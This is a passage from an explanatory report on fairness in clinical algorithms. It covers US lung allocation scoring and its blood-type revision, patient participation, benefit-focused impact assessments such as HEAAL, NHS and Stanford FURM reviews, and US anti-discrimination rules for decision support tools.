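Patients cannot decide individually who receives a donated lung, because a lung given to one patient is unavailable to another. In 2024, 3,710 people joined the American lung waiting list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs, began ranking patients by a new score on 9 March 2023.

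This composite allocation score is out of 100 and uses two risk models, but it is not a clinical prediction model. One model estimates how long a patient would live over the next year without a transplant, and the other estimates survival over the five years after one. Patients also get points for being under 18, having once donated an organ, being hard to match and being close to the donor.

The old rules for allocating donor lungs sorted patients into categories. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a much healthier patient at 249, because the first category ended at 250. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) works out from past rankings how much each factor had counted under these rules.

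OPTN then asked the public which factors should matter most. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) describes an online exercise that showed participants two factors at a time, such as medical urgency and being under 18. Participants chose the more important factor and rated how much more important it was, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Software combined the comparisons into a percentage weight for each factor. If there were only two factors, a rating of 3 would give the chosen factor a weight of 75% and the other 25%.

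The exercise had 196 participants, who spent an average of eight minutes on it. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. Hospital staff were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, ranked previous living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Alcorn also calculated results that weight six groups equally, so that hospital staff would not dominate, and the table uses those results.

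| Factor | Old rules (estimated) | Public exercise | Score from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Being hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Age (under 18 in the exercise and new score) | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ | Not included | 11% | 5% |
| Distance and travel | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The 81% overstates how much distance mattered in practice, because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one more than 4,000 nautical miles away. When the analysts used more realistic figures, distance was still the most important factor under the old rules.

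The new lung allocation score reflects some of the public's preferences. The old score had counted urgency twice as heavily as survival after transplant. Every group wanted survival to count for more, and the committee in charge gave the two equal weight. Participants had also complained that one year was too short a period to judge survival. The committee switched to five years after an analysis showed that the longer forecast was about as reliable (Miller and Alcorn, 2021, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*).

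The participants were consulted, and had unusual influence, but they did not set the weights. The committee did the same exercise and gave urgency 27%, compared with the public's 18%. It tested ten sets of weights in computer simulations before choosing. The documents also differ on what the public wanted. Miller and Alcorn put the public's weight for being hard to match at about 40%, while Alcorn's own report puts it at 18%.

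Participants also had to answer before anyone had simulated the consequences. A later simulation predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list if urgency and survival had equal weight, and 231 if urgency counted double. Both figures were far below the 435 predicted under the old rules. The share of recipients dying within two years of their transplant would be 23.4% with equal weights and 23.7% if urgency counted double. Some participants might have ranked urgency higher if they had seen these figures.

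### Patients with type O blood

People with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules generally offered lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new score replaced this preference with up to five points for having a blood type that is hard to match. Type O patients, who are compatible with about half of donors, got less than half a point. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains that the committee had used a steep curve, which kept most of the points for patients who could accept hardly any donors.

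Type O patients received 276 transplants in the three months after the launch, down from 308 in the three months before, while patients of every other blood type received more. Type O patients made up about half the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 46% to 35%.

The committee had considered giving type O patients more points but decided against it because its simulations predicted that they would gain anyway. The simulations were wrong because they had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, including incompatible lungs that surgeons would almost never use. Analysts found the mistake while trying to explain why the real figures did not match the forecast. OPTN had planned from the start to monitor transplants by blood type, and staff at transplant hospitals were also reporting a growing queue of type O patients.

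OPTN revised the score on 27 September 2023, after giving the public two weeks to comment. Type O patients now get the full five points instead of half a point, and type B patients get 2.2 instead of 0.2. The weight for blood type stayed at 5%, and the increases came from changing the curve that converts blood type into points. OPTN had asked the public how much being hard to match should count, but the committee chose the curve.

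Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared adult patients in the six and a half months before and after the revision. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% but remained about half the rate for similar type A patients before the change. The gap between short and tall patients also narrowed, although OPTN had not changed the points for height.

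Lyden and colleagues estimate that if OPTN had used the revised points from the beginning, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and five fewer deaths, while patients with types A and B would have had about five more deaths. The revision therefore seems to have spread the risk of dying more evenly without reducing the total number of deaths. Whether to do that is a question of fairness, on which the public has as much standing as the experts.

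Type O blood is more common among Black and Hispanic Americans than among White Americans, so the original error probably hurt those groups more. The size of any such effect is unknown because Lyden and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups.

The new system may still have helped type O patients overall. Lyden and colleagues cite monitoring data in which these patients' death rate on the waiting list fell by about 32% between the launch and the revision, even though they were receiving transplants more slowly. One possible reason is that the sickest patients no longer had to wait behind healthier ones who lived closer to the donor. But the new system also meant that lungs traveled farther. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reports a median distance between donor and transplant hospital of 417 nautical miles after the revision,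 up from 193 under the old rules. Because the public had ranked efficiency last, many participants might accept the longer distances.

### Rating language models for bias

Patients can judge whether a chatbot's answer is biased, even though they cannot set a threshold for it. For *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (2024), Stephen Pfohl, who led the statin study, and other colleagues asked physicians, health equity experts and consumers to assess answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, for bias.

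The researchers first worked with equity experts to develop a rating form that covered several kinds of bias, such as stereotyped language, information that is inaccurate for some groups and a failure to challenge a prejudiced question. They also assembled seven sets of medical questions, many of which they designed to provoke biased answers. With this approach, they found problems that narrower tests could miss, and they concluded that raters need varied backgrounds and expertise.

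In this study, consumers audited a finished model. They could report bias but had no say in what Google did about it, and the researchers acknowledge that such ratings can't show whether using a model would lead to equitable health outcomes. Some later work has not included patients even as auditors. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a large test of medical conversations, uses scoring criteria from 262 physicians.

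### How often patients take part, and at what stage

Studies of clinical AI rarely report patient involvement. Two recent reviews checked for it using TRIPOD+AI. In *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, which covers models for chronic lung disease, one of 13 studies reported involvement. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, eight of nine studies did not mention it. Both samples are small, and some teams may have involved patients without reporting it.

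Health research in general does not do much better. *Patient Bridge Role* cites an analysis of 3,000 papers from 2020 that found 79% reported nothing about involvement. Journals in the BMJ family require a statement on involvement, and *SPIRIT 2025* notes that about 40% of these statements describe some. The requirement may have encouraged researchers to involve patients, or these journals may attract researchers who already do.

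When patients do take part, they usually do so early on. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 participatory studies of digital tools for cancer care. Thirty-two involved people in design and early development, ten involved them in implementation, and some did both. None involved them in governance or in monitoring after launch, the stages at which a hospital would discover something like the type O problem. The findings may have limited relevance to AI specifically, since 35 of the 40 tools were ordinary apps, websites and telehealth services.

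Rambach and colleagues focused on AI and found 37 projects in which clinical staff had helped to develop or test a decision-support system. Physicians took part in nearly all of them and nurses in many. Patients took part in only a few, partly because the reviewers had searched for staff involvement. In six projects, clinicians helped to choose the variables for the model. More often they commented on screens and explanations, while developers kept control of the model. Most projects did not discuss fairness or bias with participants, and participants raised such concerns directly in only four.

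*Voices in the Loop* also finds little participation in building models, but in the 131 projects it covers, people often took part in evaluation and oversight as well as in setting the agenda. Many of those projects are outside healthcare, which suggests that hospitals could involve patients in monitoring if they chose to.

There is much less evidence on what participation achieves. According to Dantas and colleagues, most studies measured whether people found a tool usable, acceptable or helpful, and very few measured fairness, transparency or trust. Rambach and colleagues describe projects in which clinicians' comments led to changes in a system's logic or interface. Neither review reports a project in which participation improved patients' health or narrowed a gap between groups. The lung score comes closest, because its documents link public preferences to particular weights and other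 reports track patient outcomes. But the rules and simulations changed at the same time as the public's contribution, so nobody can say how much of the result was due to that contribution.

### Objections to participation, and replies

Critics often object that participants are not typical of the people a system will affect. In the lung exercise, most of the patients and relatives were transplant recipients or their family members. People who had died waiting for a transplant could not take part, and people whose doctors had never referred them for one had little reason to. Organisers can make participation more representative by recruiting through community groups, or by giving each group equal weight as Alcorn did, but neither brings in people who are missing altogether.

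How much it matters whether participants are representative depends on the decision. One patient who explains why her neighbours avoid the doctor can expose a biased outcome measure, even if she is not typical of patients. But an unrepresentative group that sets a threshold or a weight would impose its preferences on everyone else. Even then, the alternative is usually to leave the decision to developers or a committee of specialists, who are even less typical.

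Another objection concerns unpaid work. Rambach and colleagues point out that clinical staff often have to fit participation around their normal duties, which favours professions with more control over their time. Only five of the 37 projects reported paying participants or giving them protected time. Patients with insecure jobs or children to look after face the same difficulty, so relying on volunteers also makes participants less representative. The obvious remedy is to pay people, and *Co-Producing AI* calls for dedicated funding, but this makes participation more expensive, so some small teams will do less of it.

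The most serious criticism is that consultation can legitimise a plan developers have already settled on. Patients who first see a model when it is nearly finished can improve its wording but not its purpose, yet the developer can still advertise their involvement. Dantas and colleagues found several studies with no clear evidence that participants had influenced the data, the algorithm or its governance. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes disagreement over whether participation shifts power at all or just supports existing plans.

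Some defenders of participation respond by asking for more of it. Dantas and colleagues present a European project called MAYA as a model for their field. In MAYA, five people with personal experience of cancer work as research partners, from setting the agenda to interpreting the findings. The design is promising, but the reviewers are also using their review's findings to shape the project, and it has not yet reported results.

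Giving communities a veto would address the criticism more directly, but it would make the problem of representation worse. A dozen people could then block a model, rather than only comment on it, even though it might have helped patients they have never met. A veto is easier to justify when a community has chosen its own representatives, as an Indigenous nation can when it decides how others may use its members' data.

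A hospital that is not ready to share control can at least publish what participants asked for, what it changed and what it refused to change, with reasons. Outsiders could then judge whether the consultation had led to substantial changes or only to changes in fonts and wording.

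## Estimating who will benefit before a model is put to use

Patients and staff can warn a hospital that a plan will not work for them, but to choose between plans, the hospital also needs to estimate how much good each would do, and for whom. An impact assessment estimates this by tracing the steps from a patient's score to the phone call, the appointment and the treatment.

### Risk and benefit

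The benefit of an intervention is how much it lowers a patient's risk, and the patients at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most. Suppose a nurse-led programme would cut one woman's risk of an emergency admission from 40% to 38%, because her illness will get worse whatever the nurse does. It would cut a man's risk from 20% to 12%, because he keeps running out of tablets and the nurse can fix that. A perfectly calibrated risk model would rank the woman higher, although the man would benefit four times as much.

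Pfohl and colleagues avoided this problem in their statin study by assuming that the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. Benefit then rises with risk. A treatment that cuts risk by a quarter lowers it by five percentage points for a patient at 20% and by two points for a patient at 8%. The assumption is probably safer for a drug than for a programme that depends on travel, conversation or trust.

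Benefit is harder to measure than risk. A hospital can compare predicted risks with what happened to its patients, but it cannot observe what would have happened to them under the other choice. It has to estimate the intervention's effect from trials or careful comparisons of similar people. An assessment before launch therefore combines a local risk model with outside evidence about treatment, and the hospital still has to check the forecast after launch.

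### What an assessment has to establish

Estimating who will benefit from a model starts with identifying existing disparities. In *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024) advise hospitals to read the research on the condition, talk to people who know patients' experiences well, and then look for the same disparities in their own records. The hospital can then set a goal, which may be as modest as not making those disparities worse.

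Next, the hospital has to describe the intervention and find evidence that it works. The intervention is what somebody does in response to an alert, since the alert alone does not benefit patients. Evidence from one group may not apply to another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues give the example of the COAG study of genetic tools for choosing the dose of a blood-thinning drug. Some of the tools worked well for people of European ancestry but missed genetic variants common in African Americans.

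Capacity can matter more than accuracy. If a model flags 30 patients a day and the nurses can call only ten, the other 20 gain nothing from an accurate score. Stanford Health Care, a Californian health system, estimates such effects with a simulation tool called APLUS. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool combines the model's accuracy with limits on staff and resources and with the value of each possible outcome, such as a shorter wait in the emergency department. Kim and colleagues warn that a model that is equally accurate for everyone can still widen disparities if the clinics that serve disadvantaged patients have fewer staff to follow up its results.

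The assessors also need to know whom the programme will reach. Stanford considered a tool to find peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. One aim was to miss fewer cases among patients who were not white or not male, but Stanford's data suggested that most of the patients covered would be white. Another proposed model would have predicted emergency visits by cancer patients. Its developers had trained it on people who came to the emergency department, so it might have directed help to patients who already seek care readily.

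Old records can mislead a hospital about who will benefit from a model if doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group. Suppose ten of every 100 people in each of two groups have arterial disease, but doctors have diagnosed nine of the ten in the first group and five in the second. A model that flags all ten in each group would appear to raise one false alarm in the first group and five in the second, so it would fail a fairness check based on the records. But if the hospital examined everyone the model flagged, it would find that these apparent false alarms were missed cases, five in the second group and one in the first. Kim and colleagues use cases like this to argue that hospitals should assess algorithmic fairness and health equity separately.

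People whom the model reaches may still decline what the hospital offers, and others may be harmed even though they never received a score. Stanford's reviewers asked whether a model for spotting heart attacks would leave other emergency patients with less access to electrocardiograms. Who benefits also depends on how staff respond to a score. Behavioural emergencies on hospital wards can lead to physical restraint or sedation, and Kim and colleagues say staff can overdiagnose them in disadvantaged groups. If a model predicts a high risk of such an emergency, the hospital could prepare to restrain the patient, or it could offer support before a crisis.

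Finally, the hospital should decide in advance what would make it change or stop the project, because the choice is harder once people have worked on it for months. The rule should include a numerical threshold, a date and a person with the authority to act. Low uptake in one group is usually a reason to change how the hospital invites people, since stopping the programme would also harm those it helps. A serious complication that occurs more often than expected may be a reason to stop.

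### The effect of uptake

Suppose a calibrated model selects 100 people in each of two groups, and the average risk of those selected is 20% in both. A treatment cuts risk by a quarter, so it prevents one event for every 20 people who take it. Of those selected, 80% accept the treatment in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the hospital removes obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
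| People selected | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Events expected without treatment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| People who accept treatment | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Events averted | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

Group B gets half the benefit of group A, although the model treats both groups identically. A calibration plot would look the same for both. If the hospital raised uptake in group B to 70%, for example by offering evening appointments or paying for transport, it would avert another 1.5 events without changing the model.

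It would be hard to achieve as much with a better model. If uptake stayed at 40%, the people selected in group B would need an average risk of 35% for the treatment to avert 3.5 events. A model can reach that figure only if enough people in the group are at such high risk and the data can distinguish them from the rest.

These sums assume that people who accept have the same average risk as those who decline. If the sickest people find it hardest to attend, the treatment averts fewer than two events in group B at first, and help with transport could be worth more than the table shows. The hospital should also find out why people decline. Some will have understood the offer and decided against the treatment, and a hospital that respects patients should expect less than 100% uptake.

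### Subgroup net benefit

The uptake example compares groups that start with the same risk. When they start with different risks, ordinary net benefit gives an incomplete picture because it counts only what the model adds. If a hospital treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, even if 6% of one group and 2% of another go on to develop the disease. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore propose a measure that includes the starting difference:

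Subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the proportion of the group who would have the outcome without treatment, and λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. To derive the formula, the researchers give a true negative a utility of 1 and a false negative a utility of 0. Before anyone is treated, the group's average utility is therefore 1 − π, the share of people who stay free of the outcome. Treating someone who needs it adds λ. The researchers suggest setting λ to the proportion by which treatment lowers the risk of the outcome, or of a related harm such as death from the disease. Each group can have its own λ and its own threshold.

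The invented example that introduced net benefit also shows the effect of the extra term. In group A, 100 of 1,000 patients had the outcome and the model's net benefit was 0.04. In group B, 50 of 1,000 had the outcome and the net benefit was 0.01. With a treatment that cuts risk by a quarter, subgroup net benefit rises from 0.900 to 0.910 in group A and from 0.950 to 0.9525 in group B. The gap between the groups shrinks from 0.050 to 0.0425 because group A, the sicker group, gains more. The model still violates equalized odds, and an auditor who looked only at error rates would miss the improvement.

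The measure for a whole population is the average of its groups' figures, weighted by group size. A health system with enough capacity can therefore use whichever model works best in each group, so total benefit and equity do not conflict.

Subgroup net benefit describes a disparity, but people still have to judge whether it is unfair. A comparison by age would nearly always show that older people are worse off, which few would call unfair. The measure also covers one disease at a time, so the group that is worst off for lung cancer may be better off in most other respects.

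### Diabetes prevention and lung screening

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on data from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. One model predicted which of 477,558 people would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a risk of 15% or more would join a diet and exercise programme, which the researchers assumed would cut risk by 58%, the figure reported for an existing prevention programme. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people, so a gain of one point is worth as much as sparing one person in 10,000 from untreated diabetes.

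| Ethnic group | No programme | Programme guided by a model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the groups where diabetes was most common gained most. The gap between White and Asian participants narrowed by 48 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), only about a ninth of the original 421. Leaving ethnicity out of the model made it underestimate risk in the Asian group and reduced that group's gain by 32 points. Calibration therefore accounted for more than half of the group's potential gain.

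For comparison, the researchers calculated the effect of enrolling a random 5% of people, which gives every ethnic group the same chance of a place. Random enrolment also narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants, but by making both groups worse off, since most of the people enrolled did not need the programme. White participants lost more because fewer of them were going to develop diabetes.

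The calculations assume that everyone the model flags takes part and that the programme works equally well for all. If those who decline are typical of those invited, a group's gain is proportional to its uptake, so uptake is easy to add. If 80% of White participants and 40% of Asian participants accepted, the gains would be about 6 and 22 points, and the gap would narrow by 16 points instead of the 48 expected with full uptake. It would still narrow unless uptake among Asian participants fell below about an eighth of that among White participants. The finding that the programme would reduce inequality is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on uptake in each group.

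The estimates for minority groups are imprecise because only 2.1% of the participants were Asian and 1.6% were Black. The method also does not correct for label bias, as the researchers acknowledge.

The lung cancer model predicted who would develop the disease within six years, and people with a risk of 1.5% or more would have a scan. The researchers assumed that screening cuts deaths from lung cancer by 20% and compared fifths of the population by deprivation. The gains were much smaller than for diabetes, partly because lung cancer is rarer and screening less effective. The most deprived fifth gained 5.0 points per 10,000, the next fifth gained 2.1, and the other three gained less. The gap between the most and least deprived fifths narrowed from 42 points to 38. Adding deprivation to the model made no meaningful difference, although ethnicity had been useful in the diabetes model, so not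 every such variable is worth including.

### Too few places for everyone who would benefit

Total benefit and equity can conflict when places are limited. Suppose a programme has 150 places and cuts risk by a quarter for everyone who joins. A hospital gives the first 100 places to people in a deprived district whose risk is 20%, which averts five events. It could give the other 50 to people at 12% risk in a better-off district, averting 1.5 events, or to people at 8% risk in the deprived district, averting one.

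Allocating places strictly by risk averts 6.5 events. Favouring the deprived district averts six, with one more averted among its residents but 1.5 fewer elsewhere. A calibrated model can give the hospital these figures, but it cannot determine which option is better. With 50 more places, the hospital could treat everyone selected under either option and avert 7.5 events. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that adding resources is an alternative to choosing between groups.

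To study the conflict between total benefit and benefit to the most deprived in lung screening, researchers limited scans to 3% of the population, although just under 5% had a risk above the threshold. They then tried different pairs of thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else, and discarded any pair if another gave more benefit both overall and to the most deprived fifth. The remaining pairs form a Pareto front, along which any further gain for the most deprived fifth reduces the total benefit.

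From one end of the front to the other, the most deprived fifth gained 4.2 points per 10,000, while the population as a whole lost 0.8. The researchers describe the differences in the total as very small, which may understate the loss. In a population of 50,000, the 10,000 most deprived people would gain 4.2 points and the other 40,000 would together lose about 8.2, a net loss of about four. That is a substantial part of the benefit from screening, which would be at most about 13 points for those 50,000 people even without a limit on scans.

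In the poll about rides to court, most respondents were willing to give up some total benefit for a more even distribution. A health system could choose a point in the middle of the front. Showing patients and the public the available combinations seems better than leaving a data scientist to pick one by setting a single threshold.

### The HEAAL framework

Several organisations have turned such questions into formal procedures. Some laws also require assessments, but the three approaches described here began as good practice or as conditions that institutions set for themselves or others.

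The HEAAL framework came from the Health AI Partnership, a group of American health systems and other organisations. Its members met in February 2023 to work out how a hospital should assess a new tool's effect on health inequities, and the workshop drew 77 participants, according to *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*. The framework's developers, who included a community representative, spent seven months on it.

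The Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) framework has 37 procedures for assessing an existing AI tool and 34 for one that a hospital plans to build. They cover eight decision points, from identifying the problem to monitoring the tool or retiring it. To follow them, a hospital needs its own past and current patient records, the model's training data, published research, information about the local population, and interviews or surveys. The procedures list who should take part at each stage, including clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and patients. A governance committee or other designated people within the hospital oversee the risks.

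The assessment should produce a list of existing inequities, a goal for reducing them, a reasoned choice of fairness measures and a monitoring plan. If monitoring shows that the tool is not meeting the goal, the hospital should update or withdraw it.

A team at Duke tested two drafts of the HEAAL framework on its model for predicting sepsis in children. The data scientists found that the first draft made them repeat similar analyses, and they asked for clearer instructions about who had to approve what. The developers then reorganised the procedures. The project manager found that the second draft took substantial but manageable effort and helped to reveal gaps in the algorithm. Kim and colleagues report how these tests changed the framework, but do not report that Duke changed or stopped the sepsis model because of them. Teams in New York and Dallas planned to apply HEAAL to models for postpartum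 depression and for sorting patients into groups. Results from these teams would be more informative because they had not written the framework.

Cost is an obstacle. Kim and colleagues say that health systems will need significant support to apply all of HEAAL to every tool, and they want a new assessment each time another hospital considers the same tool. Repeating the assessment makes sense because staffing and patients differ between hospitals, but it would be expensive. A hospital with little money might respond by avoiding AI altogether, including tools that would help its patients. Kim and colleagues suggest paying more for products that have passed a rigorous equity assessment.

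They also worry that hospitals could use HEAAL as a rubber stamp by choosing a convenient patient group or publishing only favourable results. They propose a public register where hospitals would register their plans for an assessment before carrying it out, as researchers do with clinical trials.

### Access to NHS scans

A public body that controls data can make an assessment harder to ignore. The NHS AI Lab, a £250 million programme to speed up the safe adoption of AI in English healthcare, planned a National Medical Imaging Platform that would let companies and researchers use NHS scans to train and test their systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposes requiring applicants to assess their system's effects before they get the scans. The institute, a British research organisation, based the process on existing research and twenty interviews, according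 to techUK's *Event round-up*.

Applicants first describe the system's purpose, the people it will affect, the harm it might do and how they would reduce that harm. The platform's data access committee decides which applications go further. Workshop participants then question this account and may identify other effects, which the applicants add to their assessment. The committee grants or refuses access according to the risks and the planned safeguards. The NHS then publishes the assessment, and the applicants revise it if the system changes significantly.

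The committee can penalize applicants by refusing them data, and patients take part early enough to influence the design. But an applicant at this stage may not have a working model or a hospital that plans to use it, so nobody can yet say how many staff will follow up its results or how many patients will accept treatment. A developer with another source of scans could also avoid the process. This kind of assessment can catch a badly chosen purpose, but each hospital would still need to estimate the benefit for its own patients.

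No published evidence shows that the process has stopped or changed a project. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, still describes the assessment as "being trialled", with a database of chest scans from COVID-19 patients as an example. The page also describes the wider programme as complete, but gives no results. How the lab operated may be part of the reason. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (Cresswell and Williams, 2026), which evaluated three national programmes, including the AI Lab, found that a lack of good baseline data made outcomes hard to assess, and that the NHS rarely carried lessons from one programme to the next.

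### Stanford's assessments

Stanford has published more about its decisions. It requires every AI system proposed for use in its hospitals and clinics to go through an assessment called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. The people proposing a tool describe the model, the patients and what staff would do with the result. Analysts then simulate how useful the tool would be under realistic limits on capacity, project its finances and review its ethics.

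For the ethics review, a research team interviews eight to ten people, including the tool's developers, its likely users and patients. A standing panel of patients, whom the team trains in the basics of AI, discusses issues such as consent and how to balance false positives against false negatives. The team aims to finish within 30 days, according to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. Patients advise, but a committee of leaders from the health system and the medical school makes the decision.

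Tools that pass this stage undergo a technical assessment, and staff then plan how to measure the tools' effects. A tool first runs silently, so analysts can check its predictions without affecting care. When clinicians start to act on it, Stanford may randomise its use to find out whether patients do better.

Callahan and colleagues report the results of the first six assessments.

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Finances | Ethical concern | Result by 2024 |
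|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding peripheral arterial disease | 1,400 | Sustainable | Most patients covered would be white | Moved to implementation |
| Improving records and billing codes | 35,000 | Sustainable | Patients' own costs could rise | Moved to implementation |
| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | Sustainable | Unclear who would act on the results | Had not advanced; no reason given |
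| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Needs outside support | Could favour patients who readily seek care | Had not advanced; nurses too costly for so few patients |
| Spotting one type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | Needs outside support | Other patients could have less access to heart tracings | Not recommended; too few patients for the cost |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | Needs outside support | No testing in a clinical setting | Had not advanced; projected costs too high without support |

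These assessments affected what Stanford deployed, but the published reasons concern money and the number of patients. Callahan and colleagues say that a tool does not have to pay for itself to go ahead, yet none of the three that needed outside support had gone ahead. Both tools that advanced had raised concerns about patients' interests. Stanford HEAL-AI, which carries out the ethics reviews, says it sometimes helps the organisation "say no", but it does not name a case.

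Equity may have had more influence than the list of decisions shows. The ethics team gives feedback directly to the people proposing a tool, who may improve their plans before the committee sees them. The committee also favours projects whose ethical problems staff can monitor or fix by changing how they use the tool. For example, staff could check whether the arterial disease model finds missed cases among women and patients who are not white. Without published follow-up, outsiders cannot tell whether such changes happened or worked.

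When Stanford staff wanted GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the assessors reviewed only the ethics and allowed a pilot, because they considered estimates of usefulness and cost unnecessary. That may be reasonable for a small pilot, but the questions about reach and uptake still apply. For example, patients who rarely use the online portal would gain little from quicker replies there.

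Stanford's preference for tools that help many patients makes sense when integrating a single model can cost more than $200,000, but it also works against equity because it disfavors tools for conditions that mainly affect a small minority. A committee could avoid this by looking at the benefit to each group as well as the total, and by recording any project it rejected because too few people would benefit, even though the project would have narrowed a gap between groups.

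## Legal duties to assess discrimination and effects on rights

Stanford's leaders chose to assess its tools, but hospitals also have legal duties. American hospitals that receive federal money must make some effort to prevent discrimination through the tools their clinicians use. From December 2027, the European Union (EU) will also require some hospitals to assess an AI system's effects on people's rights before they start using it. Both duties are narrower than their titles suggest, and in July 2026 the American government abandoned the legal theory that best fits biased algorithms.

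### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. A hospital would do this if it required a higher risk score from Black patients than from White patients for the same care. A model that takes race as an input can raise the same concern.

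Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* that an organisation can be liable for this even without evidence that it intended to discriminate.

A gap between groups does not prove disparate impact by itself. In a typical case, the complainant shows that a particular practice causes the gap. The organisation can then defend the practice by showing that it serves an important and legitimate purpose, but still loses if another practice would serve that purpose about as well with less harm. An organisation that uses a calibrated cancer score with a medically justified threshold should have a good defence, even if the score flags fewer people in one group. The defence is weaker for a programme that phones patients only during office hours, because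 evening calls are an obvious alternative.

The disparate impact standard suits algorithms because discriminatory intent is hard to show. The developers of the care management model chose healthcare costs as their label, which disadvantaged Black patients, though nothing suggests they intended this.

### The American rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule and its explanation in the Federal Register (2024) define these tools broadly enough to include a paper flowchart as well as a neural network. Besides the general ban, hospitals have two duties:

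- to make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify the tools they use that have inputs measuring a protected trait;
- to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools.

Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with these duties. Since most clinical models use age or sex, a thorough hospital would list nearly all of them. The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces the rule, expects much less effort for some traits than for others. For age, a hospital may only need to show that the input is clinically justified. OCR calls the use of race "highly suspect", and its main example of reducing risk is replacing the old kidney function formula with the version that leaves race out.

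OCR also encourages hospitals to write policies, train staff and monitor a tool's effects, but does not require them to do so. HHS repeated in a letter about AI that the rule does not prescribe how hospitals should identify risks. OCR decides case by case what is reasonable. It expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small clinic. It also considers whether the hospital customised the tool, whether the developer warned of possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools.

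The rule has large gaps. Hospitals don't have to identify tools that measure a protected trait only indirectly, because OCR thought there were too many possible indirect measures. The general ban covers discrimination through such proxies, but a hospital could comply with the duty to identify tools without asking whether past spending reflects access to care.

The rule also exempts tools for scheduling, billing and staffing when they are unrelated to clinical decisions, so it would probably not cover the San Francisco model that led clinics to double-book poorer patients. OCR knew of research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients, and in 2024 it asked the public whether to extend the rule to such tools.

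Many commenters on the draft wanted hospitals to tell patients about the algorithms they use, because patients cannot easily complain about a tool they don't know about. OCR agreed that this would be good practice but declined to require it, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools. It promised to do its own reviews as well as respond to complaints.

OCR also expected hospitals to learn which traits a tool uses from the vendor disclosures that HTI-1 required. When those requirements end on 28 December 2026, hospitals will still have a duty to identify tools, but they will have to find more of the information themselves. A hospital that has reason to suspect a problem must still consult public sources or ask the developer. But OCR considers what the developer told the hospital, so a hospital that receives less information might also face a lower standard.

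### Whether the rule is still in force

The rule on decision support tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed those parts in the Federal Register (2026). The list does not include the section on decision support tools, and HHS confirmed that the other provisions still apply. In June 2026 HHS announced that OCR would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, colour, national origin, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination.

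It is less clear that anyone is enforcing the duties on decision support tools. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned its members that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and was reorganising, which made its intentions "less clear". HHS does still use Section 1557, and in September 2026 it announced that OCR had found violations in admissions to Duke's medical school (HHS, 2026). But as of December 2026, no public enforcement case appears to rest on the duties to identify tools and reduce risk, which began to apply 19 months earlier.

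### The repeal of disparate impact

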